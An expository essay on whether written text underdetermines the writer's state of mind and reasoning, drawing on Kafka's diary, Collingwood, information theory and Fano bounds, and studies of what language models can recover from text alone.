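# Whether written text underdetermines the cognition that produced it

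## What does it mean for a text to underdetermine the thinking behind it?

Readers routinely infer what a writer meant from a letter, or what a writer felt from a diary. A text underdetermines the thinking behind it when it fits two or more different accounts of that thinking. On 2 August 1914, Franz Kafka wrote in his diary, "Germany has declared war on Russia. – Swimming in the afternoon." Some critics cite this entry as proof that Kafka lived far from the political world, a reading that Preece (2006), in *The case for a political reading*, thinks needs a second look. *Kafka's Trials*, a review in First Things, asks whether Kafka was being ironic or had failed to grasp that a world war and a swim differ in scale. *Kafka Agonistes* (The Hudson Review, 2023) says he noted the war as if it were one of his social engagements. He might also have been frightened and short of words, or just in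 a hurry.

One way to picture the problem is as a lossy projection. In geometry a projection flattens a solid onto a plane, and a ball and an upright cylinder cast the same round shadow when the light comes from directly above. Writing likewise takes a state of mind, with its sensations, background beliefs and half-considered alternatives, and leaves a string of characters. Many states end in the same string. The same state could also have led to a different sentence on another day, so the relation is one of probabilities. Let z stand for a state of mind and x for a text. A reader who is weighing two candidate states can use Bayes' rule:

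P(z₁ | x) / P(z₂ | x) = [P(z₁) / P(z₂)] × [P(x | z₁) / P(x | z₂)]

The left side is the odds after reading. The first bracket is the odds before reading, which come from whatever else the reader knows about the writer. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable this text is if the writer was in one state than if he was in the other. Suppose an ironic Kafka would write such a line on three days in a hundred, and an oblivious Kafka on one. The entry then triples the odds on irony. A reader who started with odds of one to five on irony should now put them at three to five, and so should still think obliviousness more likely.

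### Missing from the page, or beyond recovery

Someone who calls text a poor record of a mind may mean that the text doesn't state some of the writer's thinking, that this thinking left no trace in the text, or that it left a trace nobody has yet been able to read. People often confuse these claims, which have very different consequences.

A text nearly always leaves something out. Kafka's entry doesn't mention whether he was afraid or what the water was like. But a mental state can leave a trace without being named, because a trace is any statistical effect of the state on the words written, whether or not a reader notices it. A frightened writer might write shorter sentences without ever using the word "afraid". A gap can also be a trace. Max Brod, Kafka's friend and first editor, warned in a postscript quoted in Literary Hub's *Franz Kafka, the Ultimate Self-Doubting Writer* that a diary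 resembles a defective barometer that registers only the lows. If he was right, Kafka's blank days were on average better than his written ones, so a blank is informative to readers who know the habit, while others will take the diary for a fair sample and conclude that he was always wretched. This inference is limited because a long gap could come from illness as easily as from contentment. Kafka had his first lung haemorrhage in August 1917 and left no entries for 1918.

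The claim that a state left no trace is much stronger. It means that every text the person could have written was exactly as probable with the state as without it, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. Only this makes a state unrecoverable from text. The British philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood offers some possible examples in *The Idea of History* (1946). When Euclid composed his proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, he may have been in a good temper, with a slave standing behind his right shoulder. He may also have thought that the theorem would help him prove something about the angle in a semicircle. Collingwood counts these among the things we cannot know. This is plausible for the slave, since it is hard to see how his position would have changed the proof. It is less certain for the thought about the semicircle, because an author with a later theorem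 in mind may arrange the earlier ones to suit it, and readers can see that arrangement in the text.

An unread trace, by contrast, reflects the limits of its readers, and better readers may be able to read it. Collingwood argued that when historians call a period a dark age, they show only that they cannot rethink the thoughts by which people then lived. A failed attempt to read a state from text is therefore weak evidence that the state left no trace, and weaker still if few people have tried.

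More text resolves some underdetermination. Louis XVI's diary entry for 14 July 1789, the day the Bastille fell, was "rien" (nothing). On its own, the word could express indifference, ignorance or despair. The rest of the diary narrows the choice, because the king used it to log his hunting and official engagements. The storming of the Bastille was neither, so an article in History Today treats the entry as insignificant. Kafka's line is harder to interpret. Four days later he wrote that his talent for portraying his inner life had pushed every other matter into the background, which favours plain self-absorption. But the critic in The Hudson Review takes the violence in his fiction as a sign that the slaughter of the war had influenced him.

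More pages can settle which state produced a text only if that state is identifiable, meaning that unlimited evidence of the same kind would distinguish it from its rivals. If two rival accounts give every possible text the same probability, no number of pages will change the odds between them. But if each page raised the odds of the true account by only one per cent, a thousand independent pages would multiply those odds by about 21,000.

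### What a reader may be trying to recover

That calculation assumes that whatever the reader is after stays the same for a thousand pages. Some of the things people look for in a text do, and others are gone by the next paragraph. There are four main targets:

- intended meaning, or what the writer wanted to convey (in Kafka's case, a plain record or an irony);
- a momentary state, which is a feeling, perception or thought that lasts seconds to hours, such as any alarm he felt at the news;
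- a trait, which is a feature of a person that lasts months or years, such as a settled indifference to politics or a chronic illness;
- a process, which is the sequence of mental steps that leads from what a person perceives and wants to the words written.

Evidence about a trait can accumulate over a lifetime of writing, but the only evidence about a momentary state may be the few words the person wrote while it lasted, and perhaps what they remember of it afterwards.

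The process behind a text raises a further difficulty, usually described in terms from the British neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr separated what a system computes, and why, from how it computes it, which includes how it represents information and what steps it applies. He treated the physical machinery as a further level. His example was a cash register, which does addition. It might add decimal digits, carrying from right to left as children learn to, or it might add in binary, and the customer's receipt would be the same either way.

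People differ in the same way. Suppose pupils are told that two consecutive perfect squares differ by 35 and are asked for the larger one. One pupil calls the smaller root n, solves 2n + 1 = 35 to get n = 17, and squares 18. Another remembers that the difference between consecutive squares equals the sum of their roots, and splits 35 into 17 and 18. A third recites the squares until reaching 289 and 324, which differ by 35. All three write "324", which is good evidence of what they computed but almost no evidence of how they computed it.

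### Why language models revived the question

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the procedure in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, to improve the predictions, often over trillions of words from books, websites and articles. To make a chatbot, developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

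During the first stage, the network learns only from text and has no contact with writers. A human reader of Kafka's diary has a lifetime of experience with other people, so it is difficult to separate what the reader found on the page from what he or she supplied. Anything the network captures about writers' beliefs, moods or reasons must have come from text or from the way the network is built to learn. This made it possible to investigate an old philosophical question partly by experiment. Millière and Buckner ask a related question, whether a model that only ever learns to predict the next token can form representations of the world that the text describes. They warn against settling this by argument alone. They call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that such a model merely predicts tokens because that is what its training rewarded. The inference mistakes the objective that shaped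 a system for a full account of what the system does.

On one view, text records too little of the thinking behind it. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, collects experiences that resist words, among them the look of a face, mystical states and pain. He cites the critic Elaine Scarry, who argued that severe pain destroys language and reduces the sufferer to cries. But the McGill Pain Questionnaire asks patients to choose among adjectives, and words such as "throbbing", "pulsing" and "beating" share a dimension, an on-off rhythm. No single adjective conveys much, but the group carries information about what the patient feels. Trott does not think this makes pain expressible, and he suggests that a partial and very lossy map may be the most anyone can hope for.

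The opposing view is that predicting enough text requires modelling its causes. A predictor that infers that a diarist is ill will predict the next entry better than one that does not, so training that rewards good prediction also rewards inferring the illness. On this view, the diarist need not mention being ill, as long as the illness affects the words. Pointing out that people leave many things out of their writing is therefore not an objection. It would be an objection if some causes left no trace in the text, because inferring them would not improve prediction, or if different processes produced the same texts, because modelling any of them would improve prediction equally.

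Trott concedes much to the second camp. If a researcher can set a task in words and mark the answer in words, he sees no reason in principle why a system could not learn to do the task from words alone. But he doubts that the system would have to solve it the way humans do. At the extreme, its solution could be a giant lookup table, like the one in the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a store of every possible exchange. In Marr's terms, Trott accepts that a system could learn what to compute from text, but doubts that its outputs would reveal how it does the computation.

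Reconstructed reasoning can be useful even if that doubt is never settled. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web text as the compressed outcome of a longer train of thought and have a language model write out the missing thoughts. One of their examples is the problem about the two squares, where the inserted reasoning takes the algebraic route. A small model trained on mathematical web pages with such thoughts added scored 25.4% on MATH, a test of competition problems, against 5.7% for one trained on the raw pages. The gain shows that the invented reasoning is useful to a learner, but it is poor evidence that the reasoning matches what the pages' writers had in mind, since a sound route that no writer took could help a learner just as much.

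### Collingwood's division between thought and feeling

Historians faced this problem long before neural networks existed. Collingwood, a philosopher and archaeologist, argued that a historian knows past thought by re-enacting it. A historian reading an emperor's edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman law, must not only translate it but also envisage the situation as the emperor saw it, work out the possible ways of dealing with it, and see the reasons for choosing this one. Collingwood claims that in doing so the historian goes through the same process as the emperor.

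Collingwood means the claim literally, and he bases it on an argument about what makes two thoughts the same. If a person thinks "the angles are equal" for five seconds, that is one act of thought, not five. If their attention wanders for three seconds and then returns, they revive the same act. Collingwood sees no reason why a change of person should make it a different act when a gap in time does not, so a reader who follows Euclid's reasoning performs Euclid's own act. Feelings cannot be revived in this way. Past anger is gone, and at most something like it recurs. "We shall never know how the flowers smelt in the garden of Epicurus," he writes, although we have the evidence of what Epicurus thought.

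Collingwood places conditions on the optimistic half. It applies only to reflective thought, which a person carries out knowing what he or she is trying to do, and not to habits of perceiving and remembering. Collingwood admits that some early Roman emperors may have had policies that we cannot discover. A reader also needs both the writer's works and an experience sufficiently like the writer's own.

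Even with those conditions, the argument has a gap, as the example of the pupils and their squares shows. A reader who re-enacts a route to 324 has found one way to get there, but the writer may have used another. Collingwood says that a reader who re-argues Plato's case goes through Plato's actual process so far as he understands Plato rightly, but whether he does is the point in question. The problem is smaller when the writer has set out every step, but it remains, because the order of a finished proof may differ from the order in which its author found it.

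According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006, revised January 2026), critics have widely misread re-enactment as a technique for getting at hidden psychological processes. On the encyclopedia's reading, Collingwood was making a conceptual point that historians study the content of a thought, which two people can share, rather than the episode of thinking it. He was not predicting experimental results, but his distinction can be used to predict that readers, and machines that learn from text, will be good at recovering meanings, arguments and deliberate purposes, and bad at recovering sensations, feelings and unreflective habits of perception.

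The forecast about feelings has to go further than Collingwood did, because he ruled out only reliving another person's feeling. He lists the triumph of Archimedes and the bitterness of Marius among the things we cannot relive, so he evidently thought he knew that Archimedes had been triumphant and Marius bitter, and he allowed that psychology could study feelings from outside. Researchers can test the stronger claim that a reader cannot even tell from the words which feeling the writer had, by checking it against self-reports, meaning what people say about their own mental states when asked. They can also test the forecast about thought. If the reasons people write down often turn out not to be what moved them, then deliberate thought is harder to recover than Collingwood supposed, even when a writer seems to have explained everything.

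## How much can a text reveal about the writer's state of mind at all?

A likelihood ratio shows how far one text should shift the odds between two states of mind. Measuring how much a writer's texts reveal in general requires averaging over every state the writer might be in and every text they might produce. The American mathematician Claude Shannon developed the mathematics for this in 1948, in a theory of how much information a communication channel can carry.

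His basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about something before any evidence comes in. For a state of mind Z with possible values z,

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z)

where the sum runs over all the possible states. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a diarist is equally likely to be in any of eight moods, the entropy is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one mood from eight. It is lower if some moods are likelier than others.

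Conditional entropy, H(Z | X), is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once a reader has the text X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Z; X) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

Suppose a diarist is in one of eight equally likely moods, and each entry narrows these to four equally likely ones. This reduces the uncertainty about the mood from three bits to two, so the entry supplies one bit of information. The mutual information between a writer's state of mind and the text is zero only if the state makes no difference to how likely any text is.

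Because these are averages, a single text can leave a reader less certain than before. A friend who is 95% sure that the diarist is well has about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. If an odd entry lowers that confidence to 50%, the uncertainty rises to one bit. But reading cannot increase the friend's uncertainty on average over all the entries the diarist might write.

### Why processing a text cannot add information

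Readers do things to texts. They summarise them, translate them, count the pronouns or feed them to a language model, which turns them into long lists of numbers. Call the result Y. If Y depends on the writer's state only by way of the text, then

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; X)

This is the data processing inequality, and its proof is short. The information that the text and the summary jointly give about the writer can be split up in two ways:

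I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X) = I(Z; Y) + I(Z; X | Y)

Someone who already has the text (X) learns nothing more about the writer's state of mind (Z) from a summary of the text (Y), so I(Z; Y | X) is zero. The text's information about Z therefore equals the summary's information about Z plus whatever the summary left out, I(Z; X | Y). That remainder cannot be negative, so the summary holds at most as much information about the writer's state of mind as the text does.

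It is easy to overlook the condition that Y depends on the writer's state only through the text. A critic who reads Kafka's entry for 2 August 1914 alongside his letters may well learn more about his mood, because the letters are further evidence. The same goes for a language model whose training data included a biography of Kafka. General experience of how people write instead teaches a reader how probable each text is in each state, which the reader must know to extract all the information a page holds. Training on trillions of words can therefore bring a reader closer to the limit for a given page, but not past it.

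The limit also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a common cipher whose encryption key is public. Anyone with infinite computation could recover the original, so by Shannon's measure the encrypted message holds as much information as the plain one, but an ordinary reader gets almost nothing from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues define usable information as how much a text improves the best prediction that some limited family of predictors can make. By that measure decryption creates information, which they call a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this kind of processing better, as making existing information more usable without creating any new information.

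A state of mind could leave a trace in a text that no feasible reader can find. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom number generators, short programs whose output looks like pure noise to any realistic observer who lacks the starting number, although that number fixes every digit. The paper also notes that language models learn English better forwards than backwards, even though the total Shannon information is the same in both orders. How much a reader can learn from a text therefore depends partly on how hard the information is to compute. There is no particular reason to think that moods scramble prose the way a cipher does. But to show that information about a writer's state of mind is absent from a text, rather than hidden in it, one needs to know how states of mind and texts are related, and then calculate the most that any reader could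 infer.

### A ceiling for single utterances

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, calculate such ceilings for intended meaning. In their model, a speaker in a context C intends a meaning M and produces an utterance U. The context is everything apart from the current utterance, including who is speaking, what they can see and what they have already said. In one example, taken from Wittgenstein, a builder who shouts "Slab!" wants somebody to bring him a slab, although the word only names the object.

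They split a reader's uncertainty about the meaning into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side, H(M | U), is the uncertainty of someone who has only the words. H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who also shares the context, and Cheng and Cotterell take it to be small because people mostly understand one another. I(M; C | U) is how much the context would reduce the uncertainty once the words are known. A stranger who finds "Slab!" on a slip of paper can't tell whether it was an order, a warning or the answer to a question, and seeing the building site would settle most of that.

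Fano's inequality converts uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If e is the probability that a reader's guess is wrong and |M| is the number of possible meanings, then

H(M | U) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(|M| − 1)

where H₂(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability e. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it as two questions. Someone who has the guess and wants the truth can ask whether the guess is right, which carries uncertainty H₂(e). If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, they must ask which of the other |M| − 1 possibilities is correct. The answers to those questions must be enough to remove all the uncertainty that the reader was left with.

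In the earlier example of eight equally likely moods, 2 bits of uncertainty remain after reading. Setting H₂(e) + e log₂ 7 equal to 2 gives a minimum error rate of e ≈ 0.37, so no reader can name the right mood more than about 63% of the time. If the text left only 1 bit of uncertainty, the limit would be about 86%.

A reader can reach the 63% Fano ceiling only if one mood has a probability of 63% and the other seven share the rest equally. If the text instead narrows eight moods to four equally likely ones, the remaining uncertainty is also 2 bits, but the best possible accuracy is 25%. The true limit on accuracy may therefore be well below the Fano ceiling.

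The limit applies to language models as much as to people. A model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) are a function of the words it receives, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about the meaning than the words do.

### What the tests found

Cheng and Cotterell compared these ceilings with the performance of trained networks. They began with six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Ten of the utterances each had one fixed meaning. The meanings of the other five depended on the context, so utterance 11 meant meaning 3 in context 2 and meaning 4 in context 3. The utterance and context together always determined the meaning. The researchers varied how often speakers used the ten fixed utterances and trained a small network to guess meanings from utterances alone. Its accuracy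 rose with the information in the utterances and stayed below the ceiling in all six languages.

No reader can beat a correctly calculated ceiling on accuracy, but the ceiling can be well above what even a perfect reader achieves. In the language where 40% of utterances are plain and the rest are in code, a perfect reader is right about all the plain ones and one in ten of the coded ones, or 46% overall. Fano's inequality gives a ceiling of about 66%. The gap closes when the utterances are all plain or all in code.

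The study's test on human language used 904,996 short subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious. After a dinner together, "have chewing gum?" can only mean "do you have chewing gum?". About 20% of the subtitles dropped the pronoun, and the task was to identify which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant. A simple baseline, which uses the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I", scores 0.85. The calculated ceiling is 0.93 in the paper's figure and 0.94 in its text. The study tested six models, three trained on text and three trained on both text and images, by training a small network to identify the pronoun from each model's activations. None did much better than the baseline. Training on images gave no obvious advantage, which makes sense if the missing information was in the particular situation where each line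 was spoken.

This ceiling is less certain than the theorem behind it. Cheng and Cotterell calculated it by treating each subtitle as one of only thirteen forms, the twelve pronouns and "dropped". But a subtitle's other words can also help show who is meant. Someone who asks about chewing gum probably means "you", whereas someone who reports a headache probably means "I". Counting those words would lower the uncertainty and raise the ceiling.

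They also used 38,975 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colour chips and a listener has to pick it out. They kept only the rounds in which the listener succeeded. "Darkish red" may be enough for a listener who can see the three chips, but it covers a range of colours for a reader who can't. Because colours vary continuously, a model's guess counted as correct if it fell within a set distance of the right colour, in a colour space scaled from 0 to 1 in each dimension. With that distance set at 0.2, the ceiling was 0.70, and all six models scored below it.

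That figure is better taken as an estimate than as a proven ceiling. The researchers estimated the remaining uncertainty from the errors of a classifier built on a language model, and a better classifier would generally give a higher ceiling. The proof for continuous meanings also has a gap. It divides the space into bins and assumes that any guess within the tolerance lands in the same bin as the true colour, but if that colour is near the edge of its bin, a very close guess can fall in the next one. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for approximate answers that avoids this problem by counting how many candidates lie within the tolerance of a guess.

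Cheng and Cotterell only had the computing power to test models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and they acknowledge that stronger models might come closer to the ceilings. The more serious restriction is that every test used one utterance at a time. Their title refers to learning from textual corpora, but the theorem limits what anyone can recover from an isolated utterance, regardless of what they have learned or how, so a Mandarin speaker who sees only the subtitle faces the same ceiling as a model.

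### A long document supplies much of its own context

The missing context in their model includes the earlier conversation, and much of that is itself text. If D is the rest of the document and E is everything outside it, such as the room and the speaker's tone of voice, the context term splits again:

I(M; C | U) = I(M; D | U) + I(M; E | U, D)

A reader with the whole document already has the first part of the context term and lacks only what E would add. For a lone subtitle, D is empty, so the whole context term is missing. In a novel or a long correspondence, D may supply nearly all of it.

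Dropped pronouns show how much context can help. The models failed on this kind of problem when they had one line at a time, but *Recovering Dropped Pronouns in Chinese Conversations via Modeling Their Referents* (2019) reports that 97% of the dropped pronouns in one collection of conversations can be inferred from the seven sentences around the one with the gap. That figure counts the pronouns that are recoverable in principle, and a system may recover fewer.

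How far this reply applies depends on whom the text is for. A novelist who wants strangers to follow the story has to put the necessary context on the page. A diarist can rely on his own memory, which is why Louis XVI's "rien" puzzles people who don't know what he used his diary for. The reply also doesn't automatically apply to moods, because writers usually try to let readers work out what they mean but may not want to show how they feel.

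Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, reached a related limit in a different way. They asked what a learner could work out about a language if it could check, any number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Programmers write many such checks into code, as tests asserting that one expression equals another. If each expression keeps the same value wherever it appears, the learner succeeds. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression it is studying, then represents the expression's meaning by that string's position in the order, so expressions with the same position have the same meaning.

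The method fails when meaning depends on something hidden. Suppose a text reads, "There is a number. Five is less than it." The learner may check every value up to a thousand and find the statement true each time. The hidden number could still be 1,001, or there might be no upper limit, and similar doubt remains after any finite set of checks. A learner that knows the number is below a million can find it in about twenty checks by halving the range each time. The impossibility comes from requiring perfect answers over an unlimited range. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages.

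Their result therefore sets a stricter limit than Cheng and Cotterell's, but in a narrower setting. It holds however many checks the learner makes, whereas Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling rises once someone writes down the missing context. Neither result covers observational equivalence, where two processes give every possible text the same probability.

### How weak traces add up

A trace that is almost worthless in one sentence can be decisive in a book. Suppose that some state raises a writer's use of the word "I" from 5% of words to 6%, and that each word is independent of the others. When the writer is in that state, each word shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the truth by an average of

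0.06 ln(0.06/0.05) + 0.94 ln(0.94/0.95) ≈ 0.001

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two ways of writing, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each) when natural logarithms are used. The average is small because an "I" is evidence for the state, every other word is very slight evidence against it, and the two nearly cancel. A reader needs ln 20, or about 3 nats, to move from even odds to 20 to 1, which takes about 3,000 words.

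| Length of text | Expected uses of "I" at 5% | Expected uses at 6% | Typical chance variation | Typical change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 5 | 6 | about 2 | × 1.1 |
| 3,000 words | 150 | 180 | about 12 | × 20 |
| 100,000 words | 5,000 | 6,000 | about 70 | × 10⁴³ |

If a mood lasted for 100 words, a reader's confidence that the rate had gone up would rise from 50% to about 52%. A trait that affected 100,000 words would leave no reasonable doubt. The odds of 20 to 1 at 3,000 words apply only in a typical case. In about one text in nine of that length, chance would make the evidence favour the wrong answer, and cutting that to one in a hundred would take about 11,500 words.

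A reader may still be able to infer a short-lived state, given stronger traces or more of them. A phrase that an angry writer is a hundred times likelier to use than a calm one gives as much evidence as the writer's use of "I" over 4,600 words. Thirty habits, each as weak a sign as the use of "I", would together give a reader odds of 20 to 1 within 100 words if they were independent.

Scarlett and Cevher prove that when observations are independent once the hidden state is fixed, their joint information about that state is at most the sum of their separate contributions. Words in real texts rarely meet this condition, because other things, such as the topic, also link them. A letter about a quarrel will use "I" more often throughout than a letter about a boiler, whatever the writer's mood. If the topic sets the rate for a whole letter, then 3,000 words in one letter are closer to a single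 observation than to 3,000, and thirty letters of 100 words each would be much more useful.

Small writing habits can together identify an author. According to *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, fewer than 2,000 words can be enough to identify who wrote a novel with a clear personal style, compared with an earlier estimate of about 5,000. But a few texts are never attributed correctly, no matter how long the sample is.

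### From many writers to one

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from many people who each contributed little. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) describe the probability a model learns for a text as an average. It is the probability that a writer with particular beliefs would produce the text, averaged over all the beliefs writers might hold. For "We swung our swords", the average includes both a legendary Viking and a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker.

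Such an average can still reveal what the writers have in common. Suppose that people chose at random among the sentences they believed. Someone who had just said "John has two cats" would be as likely to say "John has a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because anyone who believes John has two cats also believes he has a cat. "John has a dog" would be less likely, because only some of these speakers believe it. Frequencies alone would then show which sentences follow from which. Merrill and colleagues prove a similar result for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief. Applying the test by counting would require about 10¹⁰ sentences if each had four words, and about 10¹⁷ if each had ten.

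Language models can estimate the probability of sentences too rare to count. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used these estimates to test whether one sentence follows from another. The test performed well above chance, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The theory behind it assumes that speakers avoid saying what their listeners can already infer, so sentences that follow from earlier ones should be rare. In fact they were more likely than others. People repeat themselves, sum up and explain, and about one sentence in 400 on Wikipedia, and one in 50 in a collection of news stories, follows from the five before it. Anyone who relied on the theory to interpret the probabilities would have got the answer backwards. Estimates of how likely a state of mind is to produce particular words therefore have to come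 from how people actually write.

Even when those probabilities are right, an average effect may be little help in judging any one person. The calculation with "I" assumed that the reader knew the writer's normal rate was 5%, but normal rates differ between people. Suppose that "I" makes up an average of 5% of the words of people without some trait and 6% for people with it, and that individuals in both groups typically differ from their group's average by one percentage point. With 5,000 people in each group, a researcher can measure the gap between the averages to within about 0.02 points, precisely enough to be certain that it is real. Yet the best rule for classifying one person, a cutoff at 5.5%, is right only 69% of the time if the groups are equally common.

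More pages from that person will not improve on 69%, because they would only measure the rate of "I" more exactly, and the classification already assumes that the reader knows it perfectly. Comparing the text with the same person's writing from before the trait appeared would help, as would other traces that vary independently of this one. Six such traces of equal strength would give average odds of about 20 to 1.

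## Could unlimited text identify the process that produced it?

The limits discussed so far come mostly from having too little text, such as a single subtitle or one person's letters. A reader with endless text from every kind of writer in every situation, and unlimited time to study it, would know exactly how probable every possible text is. This reader still could not tell observationally equivalent processes apart, because they give every text the same probability.

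### From predicting words to modelling their causes

The case for optimism is that text has causes, and a system must account for them to predict the text well. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reported in 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had described text as a shadow and said that learning to predict it means learning to predict the causal processes that cast it.

The way developers train language models gives this argument a mathematical form. Training lowers a model's average surprise at real text. The surprise at a text x is −log Q(x), where Q(x) is the probability the model gave it. If P stands for the true probabilities, then

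average surprise = H(P) + D(P ‖ Q)

The first term is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used earlier to calculate how slowly evidence builds up from a writer's use of "I". It is zero only when Q equals P, so the best possible predictor gives every text its true probability. Overlooking a diarist's illness might raise a model's loss by only a thousandth of a nat per word, but training still rewards the model for removing that excess loss.

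To give each next word the right probability, a model has to do something equivalent to weighing the hidden causes of the text. Suppose a diary so far makes it 80% likely that the writer is ill. An ill writer's next word is "tired" 5% of the time, and a healthy writer's 1%. The right probability for "tired" is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1%, or 4.2%. A model that ignored health could not keep getting such probabilities right across all possible diaries.

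Yudkowsky used the argument against the belief that a system trained on human writing can become no more capable than the writers. One of his examples is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function is a fixed recipe for turning any text into a scrambled string, and with a good one, no one is known to be able to recover the text from the string. The page is easy to make, because its author starts with the text and runs the recipe. But a model reading from left to right gets the hash first, and can predict the text only by breaking the function. Another example is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Most people could split 8,633 into 89 and 97 with some patience, but no publicly known method works for products of many hundreds of digits.

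Predicting ordinary writing poses milder versions of this problem. Scientists learn their results by doing the experiment, whereas a predictor of their paper has to work out beforehand how the experiment would go. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires understanding that person rather well.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, make a similar claim from the side of psychology and philosophy. They argue that a powerful enough learner, if forced to predict the next word well, learns the hidden structure that produced the language as well as its surface statistics. By hidden structure they mean the world as people experience it, including how perceptions relate to one another and what causes what. Much of this comes ready-made in the vocabulary. Very few people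 could invent number words, but almost everyone can learn them, and people who lack them struggle with exact quantities even if they live in a society that counts. (Whether such words also change how people think is a separate dispute.)

These arguments give good reason to expect text to reveal a great deal about its causes. But speakers of a language share the structure that Lupyan and colleagues describe, and it is very different from the steps one writer took to reach one sentence. Yudkowsky himself didn't expect predictors to work as writers do. An actress, for example, can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. He thought predicting people was a different and harder task than being a person, so it would be surprising if a system trained to do it ended up thinking like a person.

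Training scores a predictor only on how well it matches P, the distribution of the text. If two processes produce the same distribution, training therefore cannot favour one over the other.

### Two writers with the same output

Two different processes can produce every text with the same probability. Suppose one writer produces a string of H's and T's by tossing a fair coin before each letter and writing down the result. A second writer tosses one letter ahead, so she has the next letter in mind while she writes the current one. Any given string of ten letters has a probability of 1 in 1,024 from either writer, and a string of any other length is also equally likely from either. The likelihood ratio between the two writers is therefore always 1, and a perfect predictor gives each letter a 50% chance whichever writer produced it.

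Whatever the second writer has in mind after ten letters appears as the eleventh, so a reader who knows her method can recover all her thoughts, one letter late. But no reader can tell from the letters that she had thought ahead.

The same trick works for any kind of writing, because of the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of a whole text, and the right side multiplies the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. This holds for any writer, including a crime novelist who decides on the murderer before she writes a word. A second novelist could pick each word at random, using the probabilities on the right, and would produce every possible book exactly as often as she would. He would have no murderer in mind until the words he had already picked identified one. Text alone therefore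 can't prove that its writer had a plan. A preface describing the plan would not help, because the second novelist would write such prefaces just as often.

The second novelist may still think ahead. To find the right probability for his next word, he may have to consider every ending that a planner could have had in view, but he never commits to an ending before it is on the page.

Other kinds of evidence can distinguish such writers. If someone takes the coin away after the tenth letter, the first coin-tosser has to stop, but the second can write one more letter. Asking a writer about their plans is less reliable. A novelist interrupted in chapter two and asked who the murderer is can make up a name and then stick to it, so the plan may exist only because someone asked. With a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by returning it to the same point and asking many times. If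 the model had already settled on the butler, it should name him every time.

Pauses can also help identify the process. The coin-tosser who works ahead has to toss twice before her first letter and not at all before her last, so a record of her keystrokes would show a longer wait at the start. A recording of her brain might show the next letter before she writes it. But a finished text normally includes neither record.

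Limits on computation can sometimes let a reader tell apart writers who worked in different ways, from the finished text alone. The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities for writing from left to right exist, but not that anybody can calculate them. On the page of hashes, a writer who chose from left to right would have to write each hash first and then find a sensible text that matches it. Nobody is known to be able to do that, so a long list of correct pairs is excellent evidence that someone had each text before they had its hash. A tightly plotted crime novel is much weaker evidence that its writer chose the murderer before writing the clues, because improvising a murderer who fits forty clues is hard but possible.

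### Earlier proofs about hidden machinery

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem in sequential machines, which move between a finite number of internal states as they take in and put out symbols. An experimenter may feed in any symbols and read the output but may not open the machine. Moore proved that each machine has a smallest equivalent, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Any number of larger machines behave in exactly the same way, so the experimenter can never rule them out. Readers of text are in a weaker position than the experimenter, because they usually cannot choose what the writer writes about.

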